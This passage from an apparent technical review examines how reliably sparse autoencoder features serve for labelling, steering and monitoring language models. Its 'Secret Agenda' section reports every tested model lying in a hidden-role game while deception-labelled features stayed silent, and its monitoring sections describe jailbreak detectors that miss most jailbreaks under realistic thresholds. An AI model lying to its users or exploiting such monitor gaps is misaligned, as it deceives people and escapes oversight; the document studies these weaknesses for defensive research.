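The explainer can only describe the text it is given. If that text contains no chat logs, the label can't cover what the feature does in chats. Smith and colleagues found their label scores hard to interpret because the scores depended so much on the dataset. The activations used to write the label also come from one version of the model, and a feature may fire on different text after instruction tuning.

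Explainers' emphasis on strong activations matters most for monitoring. A feature that fires on 1 token in 1,000 has about 2,000 activations in 2 million tokens. An explainer that labels the feature from its top 15 activations uses less than 1% of them, while a monitor that counts any activation above zero, like the Qwen team's, uses all 2,000. Smith and colleagues note that weak activations often don't seem interpretable.

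### A precise label with poor recall

Suppose a feature has the label "threats of violence", and a team tries it on 10,000 messages, 200 of which contain a threat.

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 54 | 6 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 146 | 9,794 |

precision = 54/60 = 90%

recall = 54/200 = 27%

The strongest activations given to an explainer will almost all be on threats, so the label describes that sample reasonably well. The label would also do well on Korznikov and colleagues' test, even with a scorer that recognises every threat. Of 50 messages that activate the feature, about 45 are threats, and the scorer gets those right. Of 50 random messages that don't activate it, fewer than one is a threat on average (50 × 146/9,940 ≈ 0.7), so the scorer gets about 49 right. The label scores 94% even though the feature misses 73% of threats, because the missed threats are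 so rare among random messages.

To test real features for this problem, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new text with the same meaning as a feature's activating passages, then checked whether the feature fired on it. Many interpretable features often failed to fire, even though human reviewers confirmed that the new text resembled the original passages. Features became less sensitive on average as dictionaries got wider, which fits the earlier finding that absorption is worse in wide ones.

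### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a good label showed that an SAE had found something the model learned, an SAE for an untrained model should get bad labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

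- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of each token's embedding, so that a word never looked the same twice

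Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the main test, it read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature fired on those tokens.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

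H = −Σ q_t log q_t

Here q_t is the share of the feature's total activation in its top passages that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that fires on only one token. H tended to rise in the later layers of trained models but not in those of random models. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still got good label scores.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* attribute the similar scores to features that respond to one token, which are the easiest to label and also occur in random networks. One commenter quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers could make little sense of any feature that responded to more than one token. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, so the two sides mostly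 agree that the average label score is a poor test of what a dictionary has learned.

A plausible label can also be wrong. The label for one feature from a randomised model describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the feature fired on "Stark" in all three of its published top passages, which mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark.

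### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used ordinary trained models but kept part of each SAE random. Their three baselines were:

- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay random while the encoder learns
- a frozen encoder, whose rows stay random while the thresholds and decoder learn
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points

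These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | 14.8% | 21.5% | 43.0% | 52.5% |
| Classification accuracy, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Classification accuracy, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
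| Fact editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The fact-editing test, RAVEL, copies selected feature activations from one word to another. For example, it copies them from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the country linked to Paris but not the language. Label scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

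The paper's claim that its baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. The headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does as well as the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature classification and 20 of 30 on fact editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a decoder direction is the sum of 0.8 times its random starting direction and 0.6 times a concept direction at right angles to it. This satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept, far above chance. The encoder also learns without constraints.

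The results show that these scores need to be compared with a baseline. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and classified text at chance, but still scored 0.485 on fact editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench comes closest to a reply, because it includes an SAE in which everything is random. Its threshold was set to give the same L0 as the dictionary it was compared with, a 16K Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin also tested that dictionary with its decoder directions shuffled among the features:

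| | Original | Decoder shuffled | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Classification accuracy, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Fact editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The real dictionary clearly outscores the random one on all three tests, though its label score is only about 0.1 higher. Shuffling the decoder does not change the label score because labels depend only on when a feature fires. A good label therefore gives no evidence about the direction that steering would add to the model.

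### Which SAEBench scores hold up

In one of three checks on SAEBench's general quality tests, Chanin ran each test five times on the same dictionary, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two dictionaries tested once each need to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable.

Another check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could compare each test's scores with how well an SAE had recovered those features. The last check tracked test scores during training, when they should rise.

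The spurious correlation removal (SCR) test trains a classifier on biased data, for instance data in which all the doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the features most associated with gender are set to zero. The targeted probe perturbation (TPP) test sets to zero the features that matter most for recognising one profession, and checks whether the other professions can still be recognised.

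| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 113 datasets, five features | 0.008 | Not tested separately |
| Classification, 5 datasets, five features | 0.012 | 0.65 to 0.76 (with four features) |
| Fact editing | 0.004 | Can't be tested |
| Label score | 0.016 | Can't be tested |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.086 | −0.64 |
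| TPP, 10 features | About 0.04 | −0.03 |

"True quality" here means how closely the decoder directions match the known features. Label scores and fact editing need real language, so they can't be tested on artificial activations.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both did badly, and Chanin advises against using either test. SCR with 10 features ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones, and with 500 features both tests' scores fell as training went on. For TPP with 10 features, the smallest reliable difference between scores is larger than the average score of 0.025.

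The most reliable test was sae-probes, which uses 113 classification datasets. But even the better tests were poor at distinguishing similar dictionaries. When Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, only 7 of 34 measures could tell them apart with confidence, and 4 of those 7 were basic reconstruction measures.

### Reading a release's benchmark table

Chanin's figures for two Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B show how little such a table can settle:

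| Test | 16K | 65K |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.820 | 0.839 |
| Classification, 113 datasets, five features | 0.806 | 0.800 |
| Classification, 5 datasets, five features | 0.871 | 0.852 |
| Fact editing | 0.696 | 0.706 |

By the thresholds above, the wider dictionary is better on labels and fact editing, the narrower one is better on the smaller classification test, and the larger classification test shows no clear difference between them. A table like this can reveal a dictionary that is badly broken or much worse than the alternatives, but it is little help in choosing between two decent ones.

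An average label score can also hide the features that matter most. Suppose a dictionary has 16,334 features that each fire on 1 token in 10,000 and have a label score of 0.9. Another 50 features each fire on 30% of tokens and score only 0.1. The plain average is 0.90, but about 15 of the 17 features active on a typical token are the badly labelled ones. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by how often each feature fires:

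weighted score = Σ p_i s_i / Σ p_i

Here p_i is a feature's firing rate and s_i its label score. The weighted score in this example is 0.18.

Neither average is evidence about a particular feature. A feature's own label score is more relevant. It is also weak evidence that the feature is stable, since Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable features as among unstable ones.

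### "Deception" features that didn't fire on lies

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested safety-related labels on models that were lying. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret teams. Each model received a transcript that put it in round 6 as the hidden leader of one team. The other players were demanding to know its allegiance, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

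The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features while Gemma 2 was lying. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were usually inactive. Only one of the features they expected to fire, "secrecy in interactions", did so reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down did not stop the lies, although the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

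This evidence is preliminary because the paper's main text gives no firing rates and no comparison with honest answers, and some models played only a few games. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the results may not apply to lies outside a game. The features probably stayed silent because their labels came from passages about deception, such as news reports and novels, while a model that lies about its team produces text that looks like an honest denial.

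The dictionary may still contain the relevant information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect lies by Gemma 2 27B, and those using SAE features did about as well as those using raw activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selected features without using labels, by comparing activations under truthful and deceptive instructions. The best features were strongly active under one kind of instruction and nearly silent under the other, though they may have been detecting the wording of the instruction instead of the deception.

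### Relabelling a feature on one's own model and text

Before relying on a label, a user can repeat the labelling procedure on the project's model and text, and add checks that published scores don't cover.

1. Collect a few thousand texts from the intended use. Have people, or a language model that can't see the activations, mark which ones contain the concept. If it is rare, collect extra examples for measuring recall, but measure precision on the original mix.

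2. Run the texts through the exact model version and set half of them aside. From the other half, write a new label. The explainer should read weak activations as well as strong ones, and texts that fit the old label but don't activate the feature.

3. Use the half set aside to measure precision and recall for both labels, at the activation threshold that the real monitor will use.

4. Repeat the search with random features. Replace the encoder rows with random directions, and set the thresholds so that the random features fire about as often as the real ones. If the user picked the best of 16,384 real features, the control should be the best of 16,384 random ones, chosen on the same half of the texts and scored on the other.

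5. Try a word list. List the few tokens on which the feature fires most, and flag every text that contains one of them. If this works as well as the feature, the project doesn't need an SAE.

In the threats example, the team might find that 56 of the 200 threats name a weapon and that the feature fires on 52 of them. The new label "threats that name a weapon" has a precision of 52/60, or 87%, and a recall of 52/56, or 93%. The feature hasn't changed, but the team now knows it needs other features to detect veiled threats.

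The random control shows how much of the feature's score is due to what the dictionary learned. With its original label, the feature has an F1 of 0.42. If the best random feature scored 0.10, the dictionary would clearly have learned something relevant to threats. If the best random feature scored 0.38, most of the published feature's apparent success could come from searching through many candidates.

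## Steering a model with a borrowed feature

A label describes the text that makes a feature fire. Steering depends on how the later layers respond when software adds the feature's direction to the activation, and the only way to find that out is to steer with the feature and measure what changes. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a feature, either by searching the labels or, as *Qwen-Scope* also describes, by contrasting examples with and without the desired property.
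2. Choose a strength, usually by trying several multiples of the feature's maximum activation.
3. Intervene on the activation at one layer while the model writes.
4. Measure the intended change and the side effects, on prompts that played no part in the first two steps.

The contrasting examples used to choose a feature should be run through the model the user wants to steer, because Galichin and colleagues' refusal features worked far better when the team chose them on the instruct model.

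### Adding, clamping and replacing

Let h be the model's activation on a token, z the feature's activation there, d its decoder direction, x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of h, and e = h − x̂ the part that the reconstruction misses. The three common interventions are:

- adding: h′ = h + αd
- clamping: h′ = h + (c − z)d
- replacing: h′ = x̂ + (c − z)d = h + (c − z)d − e

Steering by addition adds the feature's decoder vector, at the same strength, to the model's activations at every token. It doesn't use the encoder, so errors in the vector's direction affect the result, but errors in when the feature fires don't.

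Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c, so the size of the change depends on the activation the encoder computes. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 on the base model and 7 on the instruct model for the same prompt. Clamping it to 10 adds 6 units of the decoder direction d in the base model but only 3 in the instruct model. A user who tuned c on the base model would get half the change in the instruct model and might conclude that fine-tuning had made the feature less effective. Adding 6 units of d directly, instead of clamping, makes the same change in both models.

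Clamping a feature to zero is a common way to suppress a concept, but it does nothing when the concept is present and the feature fails to activate, because the activation z is already 0. Adding a negative multiple of the feature's decoder direction d still pushes the model away from the concept in that case.

Code for clamping usually encodes h, changes one entry, decodes the result and adds e back, as Jørgensen and Hansen do. The other features cancel out, leaving the formula above. Computing z requires only one encoder row for a JumpReLU feature, but the whole encoder for a TopK feature, because its activation depends on whether its score is among the K largest.

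Replacing the activation with its edited reconstruction omits e, so the model loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If an activation has a length of 10 and the error makes up 20% of its squared length, e has a length of about 4.5, which is more than the 3-unit push in the example. This damage occurs even if the user makes no edit (c = z). It also tends to grow on a new model version or unfamiliar text, so anyone using this method needs the unedited reconstruction as a baseline.

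| Intervention | Parts of the SAE used | What a mismatch can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | One decoder direction | The effect of the direction |
| Clamping | The decoder direction and the encoder | The direction's effect and the size of the push |
| Replacing | The whole dictionary | Both of these, and the rest of the activation |

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring a given concept into its responses. They steered the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's feature labels. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

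score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a response that leaves out the concept scores zero even if it is fluent and helpful. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, picked the best one, and reported its score on five other instructions.

The dictionary matched the steered model in only one of the two cases. Gemma Scope has no instruct dictionaries for the 2B model, so Wu and colleagues used base ones there, while for the 9B model they used instruct ones. These are the averages over the two layers:

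| Method | 2B instruct, base dictionary | 9B instruct, instruct dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Adding a difference-of-means direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Adding an SAE direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Clamping an SAE feature | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894, difference of means 0.239, and adding an SAE direction 0.165. In both models, the SAE direction scored 69% as high as difference of means, so the mismatch can't be the main reason for the poor result. The comparison between models is imperfect because they also differ in size and their dictionaries differ in width.

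Clamping did worse than adding in both models, and the gap was much larger with the base dictionary. The larger gap would be expected if the mismatch distorted the encoder's readings, though model size could also explain it. The clamping formula in *AxBench* also omits the encoder's bias and threshold. If the code does the same, the encoder's reading, z, was wrong in both models.

Difference of means had the advantage of 144 labelled examples per concept. But when Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the SAE's average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They partly blame the published labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

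The steering strengths were multiples of each feature's maximum activation, another inherited number, taken from Neuronpedia. Recomputing the maximums on the benchmark's own data made little difference (0.152 against 0.165). With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench's SAE results suffered from a poor choice of features. They distinguish input features, which track what the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. To find the second kind, they project a feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

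output score = (1 − rank/V) × probability

for the highest-ranked of those tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary. (The full definition subtracts the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt.) A feature that responded to the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature for hair scored 0.81 and produced coherent sentences about hair.

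They repeated AxBench's test on the 9B instruct model with the same pairs of concepts and features, so the dictionary presumably matched the model again:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's SAE result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but much of it came from the rerun. Compared with the unfiltered rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement could come from different instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered average covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the averages for the competing methods cover all 500. A user who needs one particular concept may find that its feature fails the filter.

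Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to Stack Exchange tags, then steered the 9B instruct model by clamping those features at layers 17 and 32. On topics from several forums, this scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though still below prompting. The dictionaries must have been trained on the base model, because Gemma Scope's instruct dictionaries for the 9B model cover only layers 9, 20 and 31. A base-model dictionary can therefore steer an instruct model about as well as fine-tuning if the features are well chosen.

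Prompting also scored higher with these tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, so simple topics such as baseball may just be easier. Adding Arad and colleagues' output filter helped only slightly. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

Some features barely steer the model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features that were more active on task prompts than on neutral ones and that measurably changed the model's output. Even so, some did not respond within the tested range of strengths. Their share varied by model and layer, from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9B model to 46% at layer 36 of the same model.

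### Label scores and steering scores

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found a weak tendency for SAEs with better-labelled features to steer better. The researchers trained all 90 SAEs on the models they steered, so the study did not test reuse. They compared average label scores with AxBench steering scores using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked the same way by both scores minus the share ranked in opposite ways. It was 0.298, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. At an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54, but at 520 and 820 it was slightly negative.

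They also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token:

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j, over the k most likely tokens

ΔC_k = C_k with the feature amplified − C_k without it

With k = 2, if the top two probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.25, C_k rises from 1.04 to 1.39, so ΔC_k is 0.35. Choosing the features with the largest ΔC_k in either direction improved steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with choosing them by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected features, label scores were no longer linked to steering.

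This method needs no labelled examples, but ΔC_k measures only the size of a change. A feature that makes the text incoherent can also score highly, so the user still has to read the output.

### Steering with many features at once

When a concept is split across several features, steering with one of them may not be enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) studies methods that combine many features. Each method ranks the features by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples, then adds up the directions of the top k, each weighted by its feature's average activation.

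One test of the ranking combined the top 50 features for Gemma 2 2B with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the resulting sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did. This shows that the ranking doesn't find the best set, but the best of 32 random draws will look good partly by luck, and a user can't tell in advance which draw will steer best.

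They also compared four SAE methods with difference of means, using base models and the SAEs made for them. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Model and task | Unsteered | Difference of means | SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 |
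| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 |

In knowledge conflicts, the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. The SAE methods beat difference of means in five of the six rows, the reverse of AxBench's result. One likely reason is that the SAE methods start from the same kind of labelled examples as difference of means and use the dictionary to filter out irrelevant differences, instead of relying on one feature and its label.

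Steering that succeeds more often can also make the text less fluent. On Llama's sentiment task, one SAE method raised the success rate to 59.7% but lowered a fluency score from 4.43 to 3.98, while difference of means lowered the score only to 4.37.

Liu and colleagues propose adding features whose decoder directions are close to those of the top-ranked features, and giving less weight to those further away. This helped in every case, but by less than 5 percentage points.

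### Refusal steering with a random control

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the instruct versions of Qwen3 and tried to steer the models into refusing every request, harmful or not. The SAEs were trained on the same models that were steered, but the training text was educational web pages rather than chats.

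The researchers found candidate features by running a single refusal through the model, then kept the one that steered best. They added its direction to every token except the first. These are the refusal rates for Qwen3-4B:

| | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | Mixed set, safe | Mixed set, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.2% | 68.5% | 0.8% | 76.0% |
| Random feature | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
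| Chosen feature | 51.6% | 95.0% | 28.5% | 93.0% |

The chosen feature clearly had an effect that the random one didn't. On XSTest, whose safe prompts are meant to catch excessive refusals, it raised refusals of safe requests by 48 percentage points and refusals of unsafe ones by only 27. That suits the experiment's goal but would be a serious side effect for someone who wanted a safer assistant.

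The random feature almost eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, which also needs an explanation. The test counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so incoherent text counts as compliance. He and colleagues think the random feature disrupted the model indiscriminately. They also found that refusals of unsafe requests collapsed when they steered too strongly with the chosen feature. Without a test of the model's other abilities, the refusal rates can't show how much damage either feature did at the strength used.

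The random-feature control was also weaker than it could have been. The researchers picked their feature from many candidates, and picked the steering strength from curves on the same three datasets they used for the main results. They did no comparable search for the random feature.

### The same political features in a base and an instruct model

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, applied identical steering to both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a TopK SAE on layer 18 activations for about 190,000 tweets by members of the US Congress, then read the tweets that most strongly activated its most partisan features. Five features seemed to represent political positions, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy.

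On 84 test prompts, these five features fired occasionally in the base model but never in the instruct model, so clamping any of them to zero in the instruct model would have changed nothing on those prompts. Only 28.3% of the features active on a prompt were the same in both models.

Tam steered by adding directions, which doesn't depend on those readings. With 6 units of the anti-Biden direction added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model described them neutrally. With the progressive direction, the base model argued for the programmes and the instruct model stayed balanced. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the causal link between these directions and the generated text.

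That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Tam judged the text by reading it, and the steering experiment had no random direction for comparison. The partisan score, which measures how far an activation lies along a partisan direction ω, shifted equally in both models, but this was bound to happen:

(h + αd) · ω − h · ω = α(d · ω)

The shift doesn't depend on h, so it isn't evidence about either model, but it does show that the pushes were small in the partisan direction. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the score by 1.46, while steering along ω moved it by 12. Tam reports that earlier work changed the instruct model's political text by steering along ω, so the instruct model may just need a larger push or different features.

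Tam also doesn't specify which version's activations the SAE was trained on, so it is unclear which model the dictionary was borrowed for. The study does show that a feature and strength that work on a base model may have little visible effect on the instruct model, even when the user adds the same vector.

### Separating reuse from other causes

The AxBench and refusal results show that steering can work poorly, or have large side effects, even with a dictionary trained on the right model, so when a borrowed feature fails, reuse may not be the cause. To narrow down the cause, a borrower can steer the original model with the feature, steer the new model with it, and steer the new model with a difference-of-means direction computed from its own activations.

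| Feature on original model | Feature on new model | Difference of means on new model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Works | Reuse: search for features again on the new model |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The new model responds little to this change at this layer and strength |
| Fails | Fails | Works | A poor feature, or a dictionary without a good one |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | An unsuitable layer, strength or behaviour |

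Each test needs its own range of steering strengths, because one strength may be too weak for one model and destructive for the other. A base model may not follow instructions even without steering, so open-ended sentences are fairer prompts for it than chat requests.

### The minimum controls

Four controls are enough to catch most of the problems above.

1. **A random feature of equal norm.** Take the decoder direction of a randomly chosen feature and rescale it so that the push has the same length as the real one. With clamping, match the push actually applied on each token, not the value of c. Use at least 20 random features, since a single one may be unusual. As with the random control for labels, the random features need as wide a search as the real one had.

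2. **A difference-of-means direction.** Compute it on the steered model from the same examples used to choose the feature, and tune its strength separately. If it works as well, the dictionary adds nothing to the steering itself, though it may still help to explain what the direction contains.

3. **A second dictionary.** Repeat the search in a dictionary with another seed, width or maker. Don't just take the feature with the closest decoder direction, because in Li's vision experiments many matched features had different effects when removed. If the second dictionary offers no feature that steers the same way, the result may depend on one training run.

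4. **A capability test.** Give the steered and unsteered models the same questions on unrelated subjects, such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, and check a sample of responses for fluency. Include prompts on which the steering should change nothing, such as harmless requests when the aim is to refuse harmful ones.

The capability test also makes the other comparisons fair, because almost any method can produce a large effect if the user ignores the damage. Suppose an SAE feature raises refusals of harmful requests from 70% to 90% but lowers arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 72%. A difference-of-means direction also reaches 90% but lowers accuracy only to 78%. The SAE feature reduces accuracy four times as much for the same refusal rate, so the difference-of-means direction is the better choice. The comparison should also include a plain instruction in the prompt, which beat every SAE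 method on AxBench and needs no access to the model's activations.

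## Monitoring a model with borrowed features

A monitor relies entirely on when and how strongly its features fire. In most published comparisons, linear probes on raw activations have detected known concepts better than SAE features, even when the SAE was trained on the same model. SAE features have been more useful for helping researchers find things they didn't know to look for.

### From a feature to a detector

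A feature has one activation per token, but a monitor usually has to make one decision per message, so it must pool the activations. *GateWatch* (2026) lists the usual options: the last token's activation, the maximum over all tokens, or the sum. If a feature's activations on a four-token message are 0, 6, 0 and 1, these give 1, 6 and 7.

The maximum suits a concept that may come up only once in a message, but it causes more false alarms on long texts. Suppose a feature misfires on 1 harmless token in 10,000, independently of the other tokens. It will flag about 1% of harmless 100-token messages and 18% of harmless 2,000-token conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing designs for probes on raw activations also performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. Probes that generalised broadly required both new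 designs and more varied training data.

The monitor then compares the pooled activation with a threshold τ. For a false-alarm rate of α,

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the pooled activations on harmless messages

With 10,000 harmless messages and α = 1%, τ lies just below the 100th-highest value.

A sparse probe combines several features. The usual method picks the k features whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples, then fits a logistic regression to their pooled activations a_i:

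score = b + Σ w_i a_i

Each weight belongs to one feature, so a reviewer can see which features raised an alarm.

With TopK, reading even one feature means running the whole encoder. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used a TopK dictionary at OpenAI and, after training, replaced TopK with one threshold shared by all features, set to keep the average number of active features the same. A monitor can then compute only the features it needs.

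### A threshold set on different text

Suppose a team sets a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on web text in the base model, then uses it on chats with the instruct model. With 100,000 harmless messages a day, the team expects 1,000 false alarms, but it will get 2,000 if the feature passes the threshold twice as often on chat text. If the monitor also catches 80 harmful messages a day, the share of alarms that are real falls from 7.4% to 3.8%.

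If the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution, raising them all by only 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false positive rate from 1% to 2%.

AUROC, the most common summary of a detector's quality, can stay high while the false-alarm rate rises. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example with GPT-2 features that detect which person in a sentence receives an object. AUROC stayed at 1.00 on unfamiliar content and on reworded sentences, but the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 3% and 4%. The test was small, with 200 negative prompts per feature, and a higher threshold removed the false alarms while still catching 99% of the positives.

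Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the shift on real conversations. Their detectors look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 curated instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from two collections of real user messages, ToxicChat and WildChat. The results for linear probes on raw activations were:

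| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Jailbreaks detected | Detected after resetting to 5% on ToxicChat | Detected after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

Resetting the threshold on real messages fixed the false alarms but showed that the monitors detected far fewer jailbreaks than they had seemed to. A monitor limited to 1% false alarms would miss most jailbreaks, even though AUROC, averaged over the types of jailbreak, was between 0.88 and 0.95.

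These probes don't use SAEs, so someone who switches to a linear probe still has to set the threshold on the right text. Messages that score near the threshold need the most care. For the safety classifiers in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, how far the original prompt scored from the threshold predicted fairly well which prompts the classifier would repeatedly misjudge after a change of context or format (AUROC 0.86 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama).

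### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

Smith and colleagues expected SAE features to help most on unfamiliar text. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation.

The test used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruct version, to detect harmful intent in prompts. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The dataset had 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another.

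Another 3,850 examples tested the probes out of distribution, on kinds of text that the training data didn't contain. These examples came from other datasets and included harmless requests that look toxic, jailbreaks absent from the training set, and prompts that quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as a list of synonyms.

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and above 0.999 out of distribution. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Combining about five features closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and do well on validation examples. But these sparse probes did distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

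Part of the problem was that the published sparse autoencoders for this model had not been trained on conversations. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the performance gap with the dense probe, and several fine-tuning methods gave similar results.

Another experiment measured what the SAE's reconstructions lose by training a dense probe on them instead of on the original activations, so any drop in score couldn't be due to using too few features. On text like the training data, this probe scored only 0.002 lower than the probe on raw activations. Out of distribution, it scored 0.048 lower with the published dictionary and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned one. The reconstructions lacked information that hardly mattered until the text changed, and fine-tuning on chat data recovered less than a fifth of the loss. This suggests a limit of SAEs themselves, or at least of SAEs trained in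 the usual way.

The remaining gap for sparse probes is harder to attribute. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect a mixture of them:

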